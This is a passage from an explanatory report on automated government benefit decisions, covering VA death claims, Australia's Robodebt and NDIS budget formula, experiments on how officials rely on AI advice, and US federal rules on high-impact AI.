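VA planned to move the automation to a new platform in April 2026 and then add the changes the auditors wanted. These include better explanations, dates of receipt for the evidence and updated favourable findings in the letters. VA aimed to finish this work by 31 October 2026, and a spokesperson told Nieberg in May that it was on track to carry out the recommendations later in the year.

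By late August 2026, the status page for VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* listed two of the three recommendations as implemented. VA had revised its quality checklist and consulted its lawyers about the plan it sent to Congress. The recommendation to fix the automation was still open. Implementing the legal recommendation doesn't mean that VA amended the plan or stopped granting claims with no human involved.

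VA's written reply to the review covers future decisions and letters but includes no plan to re-examine the grants already made. VA did re-examine the 5,600 burial claims. If the best estimate is right, about 400 survivors from that one year were receiving the wrong amount or a benefit they weren't entitled to, and the auditors identified only nine of them. For burial benefits, the status page for VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* lists both recommendations as closed by September 2025.

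VA is also changing the form that supplies much of the software's data. It proposes to cut the DIC application from 20 pages to seven by December 2026, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA proposal would cut paperwork for Veterans and survivors applying for benefits* (2026). That would cut the estimated completion time from 40 minutes to 25. Grieving applicants should make fewer mistakes on a shorter form, but shortening it may also remove duplicate answers that could reveal a contradiction. VA will need to test its rules against the new form before the software starts granting claims from it.

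## Australia: automated welfare debts and computed disability budgets

The software that handles veterans' death benefits in the United States can award money but not refuse it. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments, often with no official judging the case. Australia now plans to calculate disability support budgets by formula, with an official approving each plan. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the published plans for the disability budgets describe fixed rules, not AI.

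### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's welfare agency compared the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings that recipients had declared. Unemployment benefit depends on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax figures often covered a whole year, so the software spread the annual total evenly over 26 fortnights.

A simplified example shows how this created false debts. The benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing from January to June, and correctly receives the full benefit for those 13 fortnights.

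- Annual earnings = 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000
- Averaged earnings = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- Apparent entitlement = 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100 a fortnight
- Apparent overpayment = 13 × (550 − 100) = A$5,850

She owes nothing, but averaging has assigned half her wages to the months when she was out of work. Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings were steady all year, and many people who claim unemployment benefit have irregular earnings.

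Before Robodebt, a compliance officer examined such discrepancies and could get payroll records from the employer before raising a debt. Under the scheme, the software sent the recipient a request to explain the discrepancy online. If the recipient didn't respond, or confirmed the annual total without giving fortnightly figures, the software averaged the earnings and raised the debt. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old, although the government should have had to prove that it existed.

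In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt raised against Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient, was invalid because averaged income could not establish it. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. He noted that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law.

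As early as 2017, members of the administrative appeals tribunal were rejecting averaged debts in individual cases. The government did not appeal those decisions but kept using the method on everyone else, so each successful appeal cancelled only that recipient's debt.

### From interview to budget

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for carers, therapy, equipment and other support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. About 760,000 people take part. Staff at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) currently decide which individual supports are "reasonable and necessary" and build each budget from them. In 2024 Parliament changed the law to allow a different method, called new framework planning.

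The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper published in August, sets out the planned steps:

1. An NDIA assessor interviews the participant about 12 areas of life, such as mobility, self-care and communication, and records how often they need support and how much. The questions come from a modified version of an existing assessment tool, I-CAN.
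2. A questionnaire covers the participant's circumstances, including housing, work and unpaid help from family.
3. The assessor adds any of 23 targeted assessments that apply, for needs such as epilepsy care or home modifications. Most require reports from health professionals.
4. Rules translate the answers into types of support.
5. A second set of rules, the budget method, produces an amount for each of 18 categories of support.
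6. An NDIA delegate, an employee with legal authority to make the decision, reviews the budget and approves the plan.

The budget method fixes amounts in five main ways, according to a fact sheet, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning*:

| Basis of the amount | Example |
|---|---|
| Hours of support needed, multiplied by an hourly price | Help at home |
| Level of need relative to other participants, matched to a budget | Support coordination |
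| Approved quote or benchmark price | Home modifications |
| Amount set by policy | Private transport |
| One amount for everyone eligible | Specialised driver training |

Even a budget calculated from hours and prices depends on policy choices. Suppose a man needs 30 hours of help a week, his mother provides 10 of them, and a support worker costs A$70 an hour. If the rules deduct all his mother's hours, his budget is 20 × 70 × 52 = A$72,800 a year. If they deduct only half, because she is 74 and may not be able to continue, it is 25 × 70 × 52 = A$91,000. The department proposes to adjust budgets for how often family members help and how long that help is likely to last, but hasn't published the size of the adjustment. The assessor would describe the mother's situation, and the rules would determine how much it changes the budget.

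### What staff may change

The NDIA's December 2025 public statement, *A new way of planning*, explains that the agency must by law determine a participant's budget by applying the method in the rules to the assessment report. Section 32K of the NDIS Act provides for those rules, and staff must follow them.

The agency was more specific with its own employees. NDIA's *New Framework Awareness Briefing*, a set of staff presentation notes released under freedom of information law, told managers to explain that planners would no longer build plans "from the bottom up" or need to read pages of expert reports to work out what to fund. Delegates would still approve the plan and decide its length, the periods in which the participant can spend the money, and who manages the money.

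Delegates have some power over what goes into the calculation. They check that the assessment report is complete and follows the rules, and they can arrange a replacement assessment if the participant raises a concern. But none of the published proposals gives them a general power to set a different amount because the calculated one looks wrong. The department lists the delegate's decision as the basis of assessment in only one of the 18 categories, plan management, which pays for someone to handle the participant's invoices and accounts. For community supports, it proposes a default amount instead of one set at the delegate's discretion.

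Need levels show what this could mean for a participant. Suppose therapy budgets come in levels of A$6,000, A$12,000 and A$20,000, and the middle level starts at 50 points. A man with a rare nerve disorder scores 48. The assessor has recorded his answers correctly and the agency has applied the rules correctly, but both the assessor and the delegate think he needs A$12,000 of therapy. They would have to give him A$6,000. (The department has not published real levels or scores.)

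An official can therefore conduct the assessment and understand the case well but still have no power over the size of the budget. The delegate's signature makes the plan official, but on the budget the delegate can only confirm that the agency followed the rules. This check falls short of having a human in the loop. If software calculates the budget, it will be closer to replacing officials than to assisting them in that decision, even though two officials handle the case.

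An assessor who expects the formula to produce a bad result may be tempted to change the answers. Recording that the man needs help three times a week, not twice, might put him over the threshold. This would help him, but it would reintroduce discretion secretly, and only for participants with a sympathetic assessor. If delegates could override the formula openly and record their reasons, as VA's claims processors can with their rating software, budgets would be less uniform, but auditors could see where officials had departed from the formula.

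### What the tribunal may change

Participants will still be able to ask the NDIA for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, but the questions on appeal will be narrower. At present, a reviewer can consider whether the NDIA should have funded a particular support. Under the new system, the review will examine the decision to accept the assessment as the basis for the budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026).

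| Participant's complaint | What the tribunal could do |
|---|---|
| The assessment missed or understated a need | Arrange a replacement assessment, in whole or in part |
| The delegate applied the budget method incorrectly | Apply it correctly |
| The plan has unsuitable spending periods or management | Reconsider them under the rules |
| The method gives too little for needs the assessor recorded correctly | No remedy in the department's account |

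The tribunal has the same powers as the original decision maker and must follow the same rules, so it could not move the man with the nerve disorder up a level unless a new assessment gave him a higher score. Asking for a new assessment is risky because it can also find lower needs.

Tribunal members could reject Robodebt's income averaging because no law allowed the government to establish debts that way. But the NDIS budget method will be part of the law, so the tribunal will have to apply it. A court could still strike down a rule that went beyond what the NDIS Act permits, though a participant would need to show more than a poor result in their own case.

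Participants will also have less freedom to ask for a new plan. Under a law passed in August 2026, only the participant, their plan nominee or a child's representative can request an unscheduled reassessment, and only after a significant and lasting change in the participant's needs or circumstances. The NDIA then has 90 days to decide whether to carry it out, according to its *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026). If the agency misses the deadline, the request counts as refused and the participant can seek a review, according to the newsletter abilityNEWS.

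### The December 2025 reports and the current timetable

In December 2025 The Guardian reported on an internal briefing suggesting that computers would generate NDIS plans, staff would be unable to amend them, and appeal rights would change. Later that month the NDIA promised in a statement that "real people", trained NDIS staff, would always approve plans. The statement did not mention AI, according to Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*.

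Official documents published since then largely support what the report said about staff discretion. Staff may change some features of a plan, but the rules will set most of the funding. The NDIA's promise is consistent with this, since a person can approve an amount they have no power to change. The report was also right that appeals would change, although participants keep the right to go to the tribunal.

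The claim about computers is harder to check because the August consultation paper describes a calculation without specifying whether software will perform it. Software almost certainly will, given the number of participants and categories, but a program that multiplies hours by prices is not AI in the usual sense. Some of the public debate has missed this distinction. Katherine McAlister, whose son has a terminal form of Huntington's disease, told Dubbo Photo News that "an AI bot" would decide his funding. Her main demand, that a person check every cut, applies equally to a fixed formula.

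The new system could still change because Parliament has passed the framework but the government has not made the detailed rules. The government has postponed the start from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027. Adults will move to the new system in stages until December 2030, and existing plans continue until then. The latest consultation closes on 14 October 2026, and the government expects to release draft rules and more detail on the calculations later that year. The NDIA plans more than 10,000 test assessments before the rollout, according to abilityNEWS.

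### The case for a formula

The government's strongest argument is consistency. The NDIA has no standard way to record what support a participant needs, and the department says this has led to inconsistent decisions and more disputes at the tribunal. Under a common method, people with similar needs should receive similar budgets.

A formula guarantees the same budget only for the same answers, and two assessors could record different needs for the same person, especially if the person's condition varies from day to day. The NDIA could measure this in its trials by having two assessors independently interview each participant in a sample and comparing the budgets. Consistent amounts can also be wrong. Robodebt treated people with the same annual earnings and benefits alike, and it was consistently wrong about those who had worked for half the year.

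The second argument is that participants often pay therapists and doctors for assessments to support their claims, which favours those who can afford them. The NDIA will provide the new assessment free and expects fewer people to need expensive reports, though those with complex needs will still have to supply some. Participants should also have more freedom in how they spend most of their budget, and plans will last up to five years.

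Cost is the third consideration. The Parliamentary Library (2026) says the August law is mainly meant to reduce projected growth in NDIS spending and participant numbers. The government wants annual spending to be A$55 billion by 2030, instead of the forecast A$70 billion or more, and expects the number of participants to fall to 600,000, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Fear and loathing locally as NDIS enters the unknown*. These targets are for a wider package that also covers fraud and eligibility, so they don't show how much the budget method is supposed to save.

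A formula would nevertheless make spending easier to control. If the government lowered the amount for one level of therapy, every new budget at that level would shrink without an official having to justify the reduction to a participant. The government has already made uniform cuts under the current system. According to abilityNEWS, from October 2026 it is halving budgets for social and community participation and cutting those for building daily living skills by 10%, as plans come up for renewal or reassessment.

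### Objections from disability organisations and lawyers

The government received 1,518 responses to its first consultation on the rules, held from January to March 2026. Many respondents asked whether the government would use automated decisions or algorithms, and some feared that these would reduce or replace human judgement, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026). Others worried that an assessor might see them on a good day, or that people who habitually hide the effects of their disability would receive too little.

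Many also asked what would happen when a doctor's evidence conflicted with the assessment result. The August paper partly answers this, since most targeted assessments use professional reports. But it does not explain how an assessor should resolve a disagreement about the core assessment, which determines much of the flexible budget.

Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, objected to the tool itself, complaining that nobody had yet tested it for validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people. It asked for meaningful human oversight at every stage. If the questions fail to capture an autistic person's needs, the formula will leave those needs out of the budget, and a second assessment with the same questions may well repeat the omission. The government describes the method as independently validated, but a tool that works for most participants can still fail for a particular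 group. The test assessments could reveal such a failure if the NDIA publishes separate results for each disability.

OTSi (2026), a society of occupational therapists, objected to putting a standardised tool at the centre of funding decisions. Occupational therapists have a financial interest, because they write many of the reports that the new system would make less important, but they asked only that the government delay the change and publish full draft rules first. The government has since delayed the start and promised drafts.

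Nearly all these groups complained that they could not judge the proposal without seeing the calculation. In *RVA Submission NDIS New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), Rare Voices Australia, an organisation for people with rare diseases, says the missing details include the budget method, the rules for weighing evidence and the protections on review. The August paper added the categories and the general approach to each, but not the need levels, amounts or deductions. Without them, nobody outside the government can work out what a particular participant would receive.

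The Justice and Equity Centre, a law and policy organisation, objects in its *Submission on new framework planning NDIS Rules* (2026) that the NDIA records participants' medical diagnoses and uses them to determine funding, while the notices it sends to participants list only broad categories of impairment. Participants can't correct a diagnosis if they don't know the agency is relying on it.

### Reforming the law on automated decisions

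The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said people affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review. Agencies should also explain in plain language on their websites how the process works, and let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms, the commission said. It separately recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

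The government accepted these recommendations in November 2023. A year later the Attorney-General's Department began a public consultation on a common framework for federal agencies, including which safeguards should apply before a system starts, while it runs and after it makes a decision.

If the safeguards in any such law apply only when no human makes the decision, the NDIA could argue that they don't cover NDIS budgets, because a delegate approves every plan. A better test would be whether an official has the power to change the result.

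From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act will require agencies and businesses to disclose certain uses of personal information in computer programs. The duty applies when a program makes a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision. It would probably cover software that calculated an NDIS budget for a delegate to approve. But the agency would only have to describe the practice in general terms in its privacy policy, not show participants how the program calculated their budgets.

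## Experiments on people who decide with machine advice

Agencies introduced most of their tools alongside new staff, new rules or extra overtime, so researchers can rarely tell from agency records how the software changed officials' judgement. In an experiment, they can give the same case to people with and without machine advice. They can also deliberately give wrong advice and count how many people notice.

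### A patent application that hides its prior art

Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, ran an experiment on patent examination with graduate business students, not examiners. They randomly assigned the students to look for prior art with either a machine-learning tool or an ordinary keyword search, and gave some of them advice from an expert.

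The wording of the application hid its prior art. Applicants may choose their own terms, so one who wants to avoid a rejection can describe a familiar thing in unfamiliar words, and might call a convertible's roof "a retractable textile canopy". The researchers call this problem "input incompleteness", because the text lacks the words that would lead the software to the right documents.

The machine-learning tool favoured earlier patents whose text resembled the claims. Participants needed expert knowledge of the field to find the most relevant patents. For example, someone who knows cars would recognise the textile canopy as a soft top and search for that term.

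A synonym is less likely to defeat the search tools of 2026, because SimSearch compares meanings as well as words and a language model can rewrite a query in several vocabularies. But the software still works from the applicant's wording, and applicants can use language models too. They could reword a claim until a commercial similarity tool stopped ranking the damaging document highly, though they couldn't test the new wording on SimSearch, which is closed to the public.

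The experiment therefore does not reliably show how often a current tool misses a document. It is better evidence that users who know the field get more out of a search tool, which matters if new examiners learn the job mostly by editing the software's work.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

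The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. The researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, meaning that people follow advice more when it fits a stereotype.

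Selective adherence did not reappear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more careful. That's plausible, but the effect in the second experiment could also have been due to chance.

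The experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in a human expert, so they don't show that officials check what software tells them. An official who accepted advice from either without checking it would trust both equally and miss the software's errors.

Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively in *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these can reject a bad recommendation when their own judgement is sound, but if they make the same mistake as the software, its advice only makes them more confident. A disability examiner who already thinks a thin medical file means a healthy claimant is unlikely to question a tool that finds no evidence of impairment.

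### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

An agency can compare officials using software with officials working without it, or with the software working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from earlier experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

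Officials can decide more accurately with software than without it, yet less accurately than the software alone. In an invented example, an official decides 70% of cases correctly alone, the software decides 85% correctly, and the official using the software decides 80% correctly. An agency that compares only officials with and without the tool would see the gain of ten points but miss the five points lost because of how officials overrule the software.

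The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In an update limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 mostly newer papers. Both analyses measure differences in standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between tasks scored in different ways:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
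| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI scores higher than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a test of the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the loss in the second row than for the gain in the first.

Results also varied greatly between experiments. People gained most from AI when it was better than they were at the task. They also did better when they and the AI handled different parts of the work. This suggests, for example, that an examiner would gain more from running keyword searches for what SimSearch tends to miss than from rereading SimSearch's list. But these are associations across studies that differed in many other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked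 only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

A higher score in these experiments is not enough reason for an agency to let software decide alone. The experiments measure performance on defined tasks, but a disability claim may have no settled answer, and the claimant is owed reasons that an appeal judge can examine.

### Caseworkers with right and wrong suggestions

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how 125 caseworkers responded when a chatbot was wrong about benefit rules. The caseworkers came from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for food benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), but government staff decide the applications.

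Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a pensioner can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, about imaginary clients. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that SNAP auditors often find, and two experts confirmed each answer. A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The researchers had set the suggestions in advance so that between 0 and 21 of the 45 were wrong.

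| Suggestions | Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers' answers improved with the chatbot's suggestions up to a point, but their accuracy began to fall behind the chatbot's once it was right about 80% of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, although copying its suggestions would have given them 100%.

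The same caseworkers also followed wrong suggestions. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, they answered 38% correctly with no suggestion, 73% with a right one and 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%.

From these figures it is possible to estimate how often a chatbot must be right before it does more good than harm:

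break-even accuracy = (unaided − with wrong advice) ÷ (with right advice − with wrong advice)

- All 35 questions: (38 − 18.5) ÷ (72.9 − 18.5) = 0.36
- Easy questions: (75 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7) = 0.81

A chatbot needed to be right only 36% of the time to avoid lowering caseworkers' accuracy across the whole set of questions, most of which were hard. On the easy questions it needed to be right 81% of the time, because caseworkers already knew most of the answers and wrong advice could do more harm. The 81% figure is rough, since only four questions were easy, but it suggests that the same tool could help a new adjudicator and harm an experienced one.

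The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04), and they followed the suggestions about equally often whatever the quality. They took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so most of them probably didn't spend extra time checking the advice.

The researchers had asked participants not to consult other sources, so a caseworker with the policy manual open might have caught more of the errors. But even with no clients waiting, 37% of the participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully.

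Real chatbots make mistakes often enough for this to matter. Nava's chatbot, which inspired the experiment, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 76% of a smaller set in open-ended form. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a separate test of how well models help people with SNAP, the best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers in Los Angeles tended to use the Nava chatbot less over the course of a 14-week trial. Developers are now making similar tools for the government staff who determine eligibility, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026).

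Professional training only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment in which people judged tutoring, professional tutors and members of the public both did worse when they saw a wrong AI suggestion than when they saw none. When the AI showed only a verdict and it was wrong, tutors erred 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasoning, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Patent examiners who review a rejection drafted by AI will also be reading a machine's reasoning.

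### Unemployment adjudicators in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with government officials who decide claims. An unemployment adjudicator has to find out why a worker left a job, often by sending the worker and the employer further questions. The researchers worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment to build a tool that suggests topics and drafts those questions.

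Eight adjudicators worked through 200 past claims in which the worker had resigned. Each adjudicator was randomly assigned to start with or without the tool, then alternated weekly. Two adjudicators handled each claim with the tool and two without it. Six members of the department's quality and management staff then compared the resulting questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

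All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers found no significant difference in quality. The tool sped up some simple claims, but on complicated ones adjudicators used the time they saved on drafting to edit the draft. The patent office plans to use examiners' satisfaction as one of its measures of success, which would have been misleading in Colorado.

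The tool did better when compared with past practice. Reviewers preferred its unedited questions to those the department had originally sent in 54% of 90 comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. However, they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. An agency that compared the tool only with its old files would have credited it with an improvement that adjudicators could match unaided.

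Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The adjudicators who took part may have been unusually skilled. They had no backlog and could see the relevant facts on one screen. They may also have taken more care because they were in a trial. The researchers expect the tool to help more in ordinary conditions, especially when an agency has hired many inexperienced people, but the trial did not test that.

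The experience of two adjudicators hints in favour of that view. They said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers had rated their unaided questions below their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the tool. Two people are too few to establish the effect, but greater consistency would be valuable in a programme where the result can depend on which adjudicator gets the file.

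The department needed a model that could run inside its own secure system, so the researchers used a small one, far weaker than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model might have improved quality. The trial also does not show how well adjudicators catch errors, because the researchers did not plant any.

### How many errors pass review

In an invented example, software summarises 1,000 disability files and leaves a decisive fact out of 50 of them. Reviewers read each summary and open the file when something looks odd. They catch 30 of the omissions (60%) and miss the other 20.

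The reviewers missed 40% of the errors they were there to catch, but the agency would probably still consider the arrangement a success. The summaries have led to a wrong result in only 2% of claims, which an ordinary quality check might not detect.

Suppose a full file takes an hour to read and a summary takes 15 minutes, including any time spent consulting the file. Reviewers who read the whole file catch 96% of the omissions.

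| Method | Hours | Omissions caught | Omissions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only, opening the file if something looks odd | 250 | 30 | 20 |
| Full file for every claim | 1,000 | 48 | 2 |
| Full file for a random fifth of claims | 400 | 34 | 16 |
| Full file for the riskiest fifth of claims | 400 | 39 | 11 |

Reading every file prevents 18 more errors but takes 750 hours, or about 42 hours per error, which uses up all the time the software saved. The last row applies if the agency can pick out a fifth of the files that contains half the omissions, perhaps because those files are long or badly scanned. Targeted reading then prevents nine more errors at about 17 hours each. The agency would still need to read some files at random to check whether it was targeting the right ones.

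A 60% catch rate may be optimistic. When the Los Angeles caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly less than a fifth of the time, but their questions were difficult and they couldn't look anything up. The omission rate can also be much higher. In VA's early blood-pressure claims, auditors found nearly half the summary sheets deficient.

Better software can also make reviewers less careful. If an update reduced the omissions from 50 to 30, but reviewers relaxed because they were finding fewer problems and caught only 30% of the omissions, 21 would pass, one more than before.

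### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can legitimise systems that agencies should not be using. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments want to use algorithms for decisions that they would not trust to an algorithm alone, so they require a person to oversee the result.
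2. This protects the public only if the overseer can tell good output from bad and act on the difference.
3. Research shows that people mostly can't. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and bring their own biases to both.
4. The requirement therefore fails to provide the protection that justified using the algorithm.
5. The requirement still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt flawed systems, and front-line staff take the blame when those systems fail.

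Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The Los Angeles experiment supports the third step, since caseworkers could hardly distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones. But it also shows that the fourth step does not necessarily follow from the third. The caseworkers were more accurate with even the worst chatbots than without any, so people who are bad at spotting a machine's errors can still make better decisions with its help. In the invented example, the reviewers' imperfect checks stop 30 of the 50 errors. Whether that is good enough depends on how many mistakes officials made before they had the software, which agencies seldom know.

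The fifth step is a claim about politics, which experiments on individual decisions don't test. VA reasoned as Green describes when it defended its blood-pressure summaries by saying that raters had to review all the evidence anyway. But agencies also automate without promising that a person will check each case, as VA does with death benefits and Australia did with Robodebt, so removing the promise would not necessarily make agencies more cautious.

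Defenders of oversight can add that officials do more than catch errors. Officials can phone a claimant, order a missing examination or notice that hundreds of cases have gone wrong in the same way. Green's proposal would still let them do all of this, but he objects to counting their presence as a safeguard before anyone has tested whether it works.

Testing takes time, and delay also harms people, since many of those on Social Security's fast track are dying. If a tool can only speed up awards, it would be hard to justify holding it back until the agency had measured how carefully staff check its output. The case for testing first is much stronger when the tool influences refusals, because the person harmed by a missed error may have no way to discover it.

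### What improves checking

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. The second kind is easier to add to a screen, but the results are mixed. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people, but explanations made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust. Gosciak and colleagues note that there is little evidence that warnings work, and that warnings may also put people off correct suggestions. Confidence scores can fail when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

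Showing people a model's second choice alongside its first doesn't solve the problem of wrong advice either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a model's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This helped considerably when the model's first choice was right. On the 76 questions where the first choice was wrong, people scored 24.6% with the two answers and 19.3% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

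An agency can plant known errors among real cases and count how many its staff catch, much as the Los Angeles researchers did with their wrong suggestions. The planted errors must resemble real ones, including omissions, and the agency has to remove them before any notice goes out. It also needs to plant enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If one examiner catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If an office catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53–67%. This method is therefore better for judging an office or a tool than for disciplining an individual. It measures vigilance directly, but it's less certain that it keeps people vigilant.

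Officials can record their own conclusion before they see the software's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains why measuring over-reliance requires this. If an official starts with the right answer and changes it to match wrong advice, the advice caused the error. Without a record of the first answer, researchers can't distinguish that official from one who would have been wrong anyway. The record also shows the opposite failure, in which an official keeps a wrong first answer despite correct advice.

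The drawback is that officials have to do most of the work before the software can help. They may also become attached to their first answer, which could be why patent examiners rarely changed a decision after reading the applicant's list of earlier patents. An agency could limit these problems by requiring a first judgement only in a random sample of cases, or only on the most important question, such as how long a claimant can stand.

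In a Colorado trial, adjudicators with no backlog and a clearer display wrote better questions than the department had originally sent, even without the tool. This suggests that working conditions can matter as much as software, though the trial can't separate the effect of time from that of skill or extra care. An agency could test the effect of time by randomly giving some staff lower quotas and comparing how many deliberately planted errors each group catches. If the agency raises quotas to use up all the time the software saves, staff will have no more time for checking than before.

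Gosciak and colleagues recommend quoting the relevant policy word for word, so that a caseworker can verify the software's answer. They are still studying whether this makes caseworkers more accurate. Earlier research found that citations increase people's trust, which may be misplaced if they don't open the links. Links also lead only to material the software used. When summarizing a long medical file, the software could also list the pages it didn't use, so that an examiner with limited time would know where to look for missing information.

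## Laws and rules on who must decide and how accurate the system must be

Most rules on government software depend on whether a person took part in the decision, or on how much the software's output influenced it. Few require an agency to prove that its staff can catch the software's mistakes, and none of the main rules in the United States, the European Union, Canada or Britain sets a minimum accuracy for the software.

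### The American "principal basis" test

US federal agencies follow a memorandum on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), replaced a Biden-era one in April 2025. It places extra duties on agencies that use *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to government services.

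OMB wrote "a" principal basis, so a decision can have several, and a software summary could count as one alongside a medical examination. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the duties just because an official signs it. However, under a footnote, AI can play a part in a sensitive decision without being high-impact if its output does not "actually" serve as a principal basis, and the agency judges whether this is true of its own tool.

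OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for certain kinds of decision, including rulings on requests for "critical federal services, processes, and benefits" and decisions about whether someone remains eligible for a benefit. Disability claims clearly fall under this presumption. Patents are not named, and lawyers could argue about whether a patent application is a request for a critical federal process. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

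For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes.
2. Complete an impact assessment. It covers the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, effects on rights, and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects after deployment.
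4. Train and assess the people who operate the system.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

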